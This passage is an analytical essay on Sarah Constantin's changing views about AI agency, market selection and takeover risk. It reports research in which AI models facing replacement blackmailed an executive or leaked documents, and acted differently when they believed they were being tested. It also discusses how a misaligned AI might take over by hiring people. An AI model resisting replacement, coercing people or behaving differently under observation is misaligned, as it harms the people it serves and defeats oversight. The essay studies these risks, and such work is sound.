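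Software suits agents because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. The blogger Deep Dish pointed out in 2025 that agents that did very well in METR's tests struggled to order a burrito, and that METR itself found agents did worse as tasks became messier and more like real work. Deep Dish acknowledged that they were improving on the messy tasks too. The time horizon is therefore good evidence about persistence where feedback is clear, but weaker evidence about the animal-like resourcefulness that Constantin took as the standard.

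Being able to finish a task also doesn't show that an agent will keep its goal under pressure to pursue another. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving agents a goal, then putting them in situations that favoured a competing one. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its original goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, but every model tested drifted to some extent. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to copy the pattern of the agent's own earlier actions, which a sceptic would expect of a text predictor. The experiment didn't test the kind of durability Constantin's essay discusses, because the agents had to resist a competing goal but never had to reinterpret their own in new concepts.

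### Agents that resist replacement

Self-preservation would be more worrying than persistence. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where they handled email and could act without asking for approval. In some scenarios the model learned that the company planned to replace it, and in others that the company's direction conflicted with its assigned goal. Models from every developer sometimes acted against the company without being told to, for instance by blackmailing an executive or leaking documents.

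Deep Dish dismissed a Claude blackmail test of this kind as play-acting, arguing that the researchers had set up a drama and Claude had performed it, while Claude conversations outside the laboratory end all the time without any struggle. The scenarios were contrived. Lynch and colleagues had removed most of the harmless options and put the compromising information where the model would find it, and they reported no such behaviour in real use. But one of their results counts against the play-acting explanation. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If it had been play-acting, it should have blackmailed at least as often in the second group. The evidence is imperfect, since a model's written reasoning may not be what drives its choice.

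Ordinary conversations end without the model resisting, but this is weaker evidence against self-preservation than it seems. If self-preservation is only a means to other goals, it should appear when shutdown would block a goal and the model has some way to prevent it. A chat about recipes meets neither condition. These tests still leave open whether a model has any aim that lasts beyond the scenario. In 2024, Constantin still doubted that the models of the time could robustly pursue self-protection. If a model resists replacement in one staged office and retains nothing of it after the run, this shows that a situation can bring out the behaviour without an instruction, but not that the model has a lasting interest in its own survival.

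### Whether delay means safety

All of this bears on when a dangerous agent might appear, which didn't much interest the reader who regretted Constantin's concession that alignment is difficult. That reader wrote that anyone who thought alignment was very hard and AGI merely distant ought to be very worried and might as well accept the name "doomer".

Constantin ruled out dangerous agents for the 2020s and thought them unlikely in the 2030s. Mowshowitz didn't think this showed much confidence in a long delay. He also didn't believe that a lack of money would prolong the delay, since a real agent would be enormously profitable.

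The claim that a superhuman agent won't exist soon is separate from the claim that it wouldn't be dangerous if it did exist. In the earlier illustration, such an agent takes over in 64% of the cases where it exists, so a 5% chance of one within ten years gives a risk of about 3%. If the chance within fifty years is 60%, the risk over that period is about 38%. Someone planning their next job could reasonably ignore the 3% risk, but nobody with grandchildren should ignore the 38% risk.

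Delay can still make people safer by lowering the 64%. If forty more years of alignment research cut it to 16%, the risk over fifty years would fall to about 10%. But that depends on people doing the research, and they are less likely to do it if they take "not soon" to mean "not dangerous".

A long delay could even make the arrival of agents more dangerous. Mowshowitz was glad that hobbyists were turning GPT-4 into clumsy agents, because he feared an "agent overhang", in which models become extremely capable before anyone makes them act. Weak agents fail in public and give people a chance to correct their mistakes. If Constantin was right that agency is a separate capability that ordinary progress doesn't produce, predictors would keep improving without it, and whoever finally found it could add it to a system far beyond GPT-4. A commenter on Constantin's 2024 post shared this fear and guessed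 that superhuman AGI would follow a breakthrough in agency within five years.

Readers raised the same objection to Deep Dish in 2025, telling the blogger that the essay described a doomer with longer timelines. The blogger replied that important differences remained, but conceded that a mind that thinks much faster than people would have a big advantage, and had no firm proof that an AGI would be less dangerous than a human psychopath. Constantin's essay supported a better answer than delay alone, because it also described who would have to make the missing advance and suggested that other people might talk them out of it.

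## Who would build such a system, and Constantin's 2024 change of mind

In 2023 Constantin thought the missing advance would have to come from a few "maverick dreamer types" who cared about true AGI and would work on the theory for years without recognition. Most machine learning researchers and engineers were making neural networks steadily better, which their profession rewarded straight away, and few of them had any reason to ask what a world model or a lasting goal is. Constantin also assumed it would be "career suicide" to build AI in a way the rest of the field didn't believe in.

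This made her hopeful, because such people tend to publish their ideas. Anyone could find them, talk to them one at a time and perhaps persuade them not to promote their theories too hard. She suggested that this might be "remarkably tractable", as long as the argument over AI didn't split into two camps that hated each other.

The plan only works if there are very few such people. Suppose N people could make the advance, and each has a probability q of going ahead even after hearing the case against it. If they decide independently,

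P(nobody goes ahead) = (1 − q)^N

With q at 10%, there is a 59% chance that five people will all hold back, but only about a 0.5% chance that fifty will. Even if better arguments brought q down to 2%, the chance that all fifty hold back would be only 36%.

One LessWrong reader expected more people to try to build such a system. The reader wasn't sure whether machine learning would ever produce a program that can notice its own concepts are mistaken, but didn't think this would hold AI back for long. The reader predicted that within 15 years machine learning would be everywhere, investment would have risen enormously, and the smartest people would be excited about AGI and working on whatever was still missing. The reader found the idea of talking to the dreamers hopeful, although it is less likely to work the more people there are to persuade.

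### What Constantin withdrew

Constantin accepted much of this in *Rethinking AI*, published on 24 May 2024. She now thought "the way to bet" was that the industry would sooner or later create minds as fully intelligent as ours, but she gave no date. She also wrote that she still wasn't worried emotionally, and that she mostly sympathised with AI developers rather than with activists calling for regulation. Most of her reasons for changing her mind were about the industry, and she didn't cite any experiment showing that a text predictor had learned causal reasoning.

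Her clearest mistake was expecting nobody to put serious money into robots that learn their skills through AI training. She reasoned that training in simulation had a poor record, training in the real world was expensive, and a robot with the chips to run an AI model would cost more than a conventional one that follows fixed instructions. Only the car and electronics industries used many robots of any kind, and companies could make plenty of money from chatbots and image generators, which are easier to build. Constantin admitted to feeling "a little silly" after Figure AI raised $675 million from investors including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Skild reportedly raised nearly $300 million for a general robotics model.

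This forecast had supported her argument about causal reasoning. A robot can push a barometer needle and see whether the weather changes, but a text predictor can only learn from people's reports of such experiments. If nobody funded robots, AI would have little chance to experiment on physical objects. The new funding removed that obstacle, but the robots might still not learn what Constantin thought they needed to.

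She had also misjudged the researchers. In the 2010s she had sympathised with the view that people who did serious engineering didn't fantasise about superintelligence. But by 2024 Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, had co-founded a company to build AGI. Constantin had also assumed that anyone with enough insight to get past the limits of existing methods would see that building a superintelligence was a terrible idea. She dropped that assumption partly because she had since met people who seemed to have the insight and wanted to build one anyway.

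### Selection by markets

Constantin traced these mistakes to a general belief about people. She had seen so much stagnation that she expected most people to be "cliquish, blinkered, and lazy", so she didn't assume something would happen just because it was possible and valuable. The world had neglected nuclear power, for instance, and put gene therapy on hold for more than a decade.

She still thought many people were like this, but she had overlooked selection. Suppose 99 of 100 companies stick to the usual method and one tries something strange that works. Customers and investors move to that one, it hires staff from the others, and some of the others copy it. The industry can therefore act boldly even if the average company is as timid as ever. Constantin concluded that difficulty, expense and weirdness won't permanently stop anything lucrative enough, "absent prohibition by force".

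When the reward is very large, persuading most people not to build such a system may not be enough, because investors will look for the person most willing to build it. Someone who declines on principle may only leave the money to a competitor.

The exception for prohibition covers some of Constantin's old examples, since governments did restrict nuclear power and gene therapy. It doesn't cover molecular nanotechnology, the proposed construction of machines atom by atom, which she also listed as something nobody had made a serious effort to build. The difference between nanotechnology and AI agents is probably that markets reward technology people can already see working. Nanotechnology would have needed decades of spending before anyone had a product to sell, whereas AI agents can make money while they are still unreliable, and each improvement makes them worth more. Markets are therefore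 more likely to select for agency than Constantin's 2023 essay suggested, at least the kind that gets a customer's work done.

Selection is also a reason to expect attempts, but it doesn't guarantee that they will succeed. Constantin claimed only that someone with a halfway credible plan for building more powerful AI would get "an adequate chance" to try it. Self-driving cars, one of her own examples, show the difference. She gave Tesla some credit for attempting self-driving with cameras alone, and described using lidar, which measures distances with lasers, as "cheating". Investors had funded both approaches, but in 2024 Waymo, whose cars use lidar, was already running taxis with nobody at the wheel, while Tesla's system still needed an attentive driver.

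AI workers have since tried to slow AI progress, but not in the way Constantin imagined in 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI, describes a statement by about 1,337 employees asking the US government to help pace AI progress. The signers include senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so many of the people building AI were open to the argument for restraint. Their request fits the selection argument, because the government, unlike an employee who resigns, can restrain every American company at once.

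### Robots since 2024

Investment has not yet made robots as capable as chatbots. Language models learn from more text than a person could read in 100,000 years, but there is no comparable record of robots handling objects. Goldberg (2025) argues in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that conventional engineering can close this gap by making robots useful enough to sell, which can then collect data as they work.

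BMW and Mercedes-Benz have both tried humanoid robots in their factories. But car manufacturing is one of the two industries where Constantin said robots were already common, and a trial doesn't show that a humanoid is cheaper than a conventional robot. Small error rates also matter on a production line, since a robot that handled 99% of parts correctly would still leave someone to deal with ten failures in every thousand.

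Constantin's guess about where the money would go was also partly right. Hsu (2026) is enthusiastic about robotics models in *Frontier Systems for the Physical World*, an essay from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but describes the dominant kind of AI as still built around language and code. Robots got far more funding than Constantin had expected, but chatbots remained the industry's main business.

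### What still needs an experiment

Constantin still thought that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it. She wrote that an LLM trained only on digital data is not going to invent molecular nanotechnology. She also offered to bet that no version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, would replace in vitro experiments, which use cells or molecules outside a living body. She believed that no drug would enter clinical trials unless someone had tested it in vitro before testing it on animals.

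AI-designed drugs have not made that bet look risky. Rentosertib, a lung disease treatment that Insilico Medicine developed with AI, was tested on cells and animals before patients received it. But Constantin could win this bet even if AI became extremely good at designing drugs. In vitro tests are cheap compared with clinical trials, and regulators expect some of them, such as a test on bacteria that checks whether a chemical damages DNA, so a company with a nearly perfect computer model would still run them. A more informative measure would be how many molecules chemists have to make and test before they find one that works.

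The need for experiments limits how much a superhuman AI can speed up research by thinking faster, because its thinking can't make cells grow faster. Suppose a project takes 12 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work. If an AI does the thinking a hundred times faster, the project takes 12.12 months, which is only about twice as fast. But the AI may also choose its experiments better and so need far fewer. If it needs a quarter as many, the laboratory work takes three months and the project is nearly eight times as fast.

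Constantin's position also allows for an AI that runs experiments itself, and she surveyed efforts to build one in a 2025 post, *Who's Working On It?*. She wrote that AI models used in science were "piggybacking on data collected by human scientists", and that she wouldn't call them AI scientists until they could propose a physical experiment, see the result and try again. In her view, that ability would remove one of the most important differences in principle between AIs and humans. She also wanted them to learn from failures, because a tidy table of results leaves out what the experimenters had to repair or adjust to get them. She would be confident that an AI with that kind of experience could invent new technology on its own. For a few years nobody had seemed to be trying to give AIs this experience, she wrote, but companies now existed to do so.

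Partly automated laboratories of this kind already exist. *Accelerating self-driving labs into the future* (American Institute of Physics, 2025) describes semi-autonomous systems that combine AI, automation and real-time feedback to search for new materials. It identifies managing and interpreting the varied data from experiments, simulations and theory as a major bottleneck. In *Physics Is Different* (2026), the physicist Smidt reports that AI already helps to steer some experiments as they run, while its role in other parts of physics is still speculative. Each subfield has its own equipment and kinds of data, so a tool that works in one may not work in another.

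Constantin had run into the data problem in industry and wrote about it in *The Great Data Integration Schlep*. One reader replied that a large workforce of AI researchers would work tirelessly, learn quickly and build its own tools for each dataset, so things could change surprisingly fast. Another took her post to be about the economy before superintelligence. Both readers could be right, because a bottleneck can delay very capable AI without holding it back once it arrives.

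Mathematics has moved much faster because it doesn't have this bottleneck. Clark quotes a 2026 report by the company Physical Superintelligence, whose AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a statement about the limits of quantum computers. The system completed the proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it, and the system then improved the result twice. A failed proof wastes only some computing time, so the system can try again at once. Nobody has a program that can check a new drug this way, because no one has written down all the rules that a human body follows.

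So AI's achievements in mathematics don't refute Constantin's claim about experiments, and she had good reason to expect those achievements. By the end of 2024 she was working on AI tools for mathematics at Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that funds science. Her *AI for Math Fund announcement* (Constantin, 2024), posted to a mathematics mailing list that December, invited applications for $9.2 million in grants and encouraged projects that combined AI with proof-checking software.

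It is less clear how much the need for experiments protects people from a takeover. *Monday AI Radar 19*, a 2026 newsletter, quotes a sceptic who thinks doomers wrongly treat intelligence as the only bottleneck on what an AI could do. The newsletter replies that a misaligned superintelligence couldn't wipe out humanity instantly but would eventually find a way. An AI without a laboratory could also pay people to run its experiments, as many small drug companies do. Constantin's argument is therefore strong against scenarios in which an AI designs a perfect weapon in an afternoon, but much weaker against those in which it can hire people and take its time.

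### Agency and the questions left open

In 2024 Constantin still thought agency was special, though she admitted she didn't "totally understand" it. She thought humans and other mammals clearly had it, and that it might include awareness of one's own existence. In her view, an AI would need that awareness before it could robustly protect itself or gather resources, and no model at the time had it. The agents of 2026 persist at long tasks far better than those models did, but that doesn't show whether they are aware of anything. Gathering resources may not require such awareness, since a trading program can accumulate money without being aware that it exists.

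In 2024 Constantin accepted that AGI would probably arrive, a step of the takeover argument she had previously resisted, but she found that she didn't know what to expect from it. Readers in 2023 had taken her to grant another step, that a superhuman agent would be dangerous. She now treated that as an open question, writing that she hadn't given the matter serious thought, partly because she had found theories about AGI hard to take seriously.

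She wanted to know how likely a nonhuman mind is to have goals incompatible with human life. She also wondered whether having one rigid goal might make an AI bad at operating in the real world. This resembles her earlier point about goals that have to survive a change of concepts, and it has the same weakness, since an agent might pursue a badly translated goal very effectively.

Her last question was whether selection also acts on the AIs themselves. Developers train many versions, and customers decide which ones stay in use. If people prefer helpful and harmless systems, perhaps the market is selecting for friendly AI. It is reasonable to hope that this will remove faults customers notice. But customers can select only on the behaviour they see, which may differ from how a system behaves elsewhere. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often when it wrote that it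 was being tested. Customers may also accept some risk in exchange for an agent that gets more done.

Constantin thought we could learn about AGI in advance only through a priori reasoning, which she trusted less than evidence. This was too pessimistic, because researchers can now put agents in situations where a goal conflicts with an instruction and count how often they follow each. However, the results may not carry over to a much more capable system.

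Constantin's writing on LLMs in 2025 was mostly about more immediate matters. The harms she names in the introduction to *Tech for Thinking* (2025) are cheating in schools, declining literacy and attention spans, and sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. That summer she was also publishing a series on consciousness, which had reached the sense of self by September.

The same month, in *I Vibecoded a Dispute Resolution App*, Constantin described building her first web app with Claude's help. The app, FairEnough, lets people in a dispute give their sides and asks an LLM for a verdict. She praised Claude's perfect syntax and its memory for what each part of the program did, but found that it made mistakes in basic logic. If the whole point of one function was to call another, Claude might leave out the call, even after several reminders. When something broke, it would invent elaborate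 explanations and miss a trivial error on the next line.

This resembles the person in her 2023 essay who keeps trying to fix an object on autopilot and never stops to look at it again. But it is one programmer's experience with Claude Sonnet 4, which much stronger models have since replaced. She was also copying code across by hand, so Claude wasn't running the program and receiving the errors directly.

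Some people on Twitter accused Constantin of summoning demons with FairEnough. She answered that it wouldn't take over the world by accident, because "that doesn't happen", and that she doubted even 50 people would ever put it to practical use. Her reply is fair for a hobby project, but it doesn't address the takeover argument, which is about a system that pursues control on purpose.

A footnote to the same post is more relevant to her earlier argument. Constantin had written that an LLM's output is only as good as the human work it learned from, but the footnote qualifies this for programming. Developers had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to write code that worked, and she accepted that such a model could in principle discover solutions "that no human programmer ever did".
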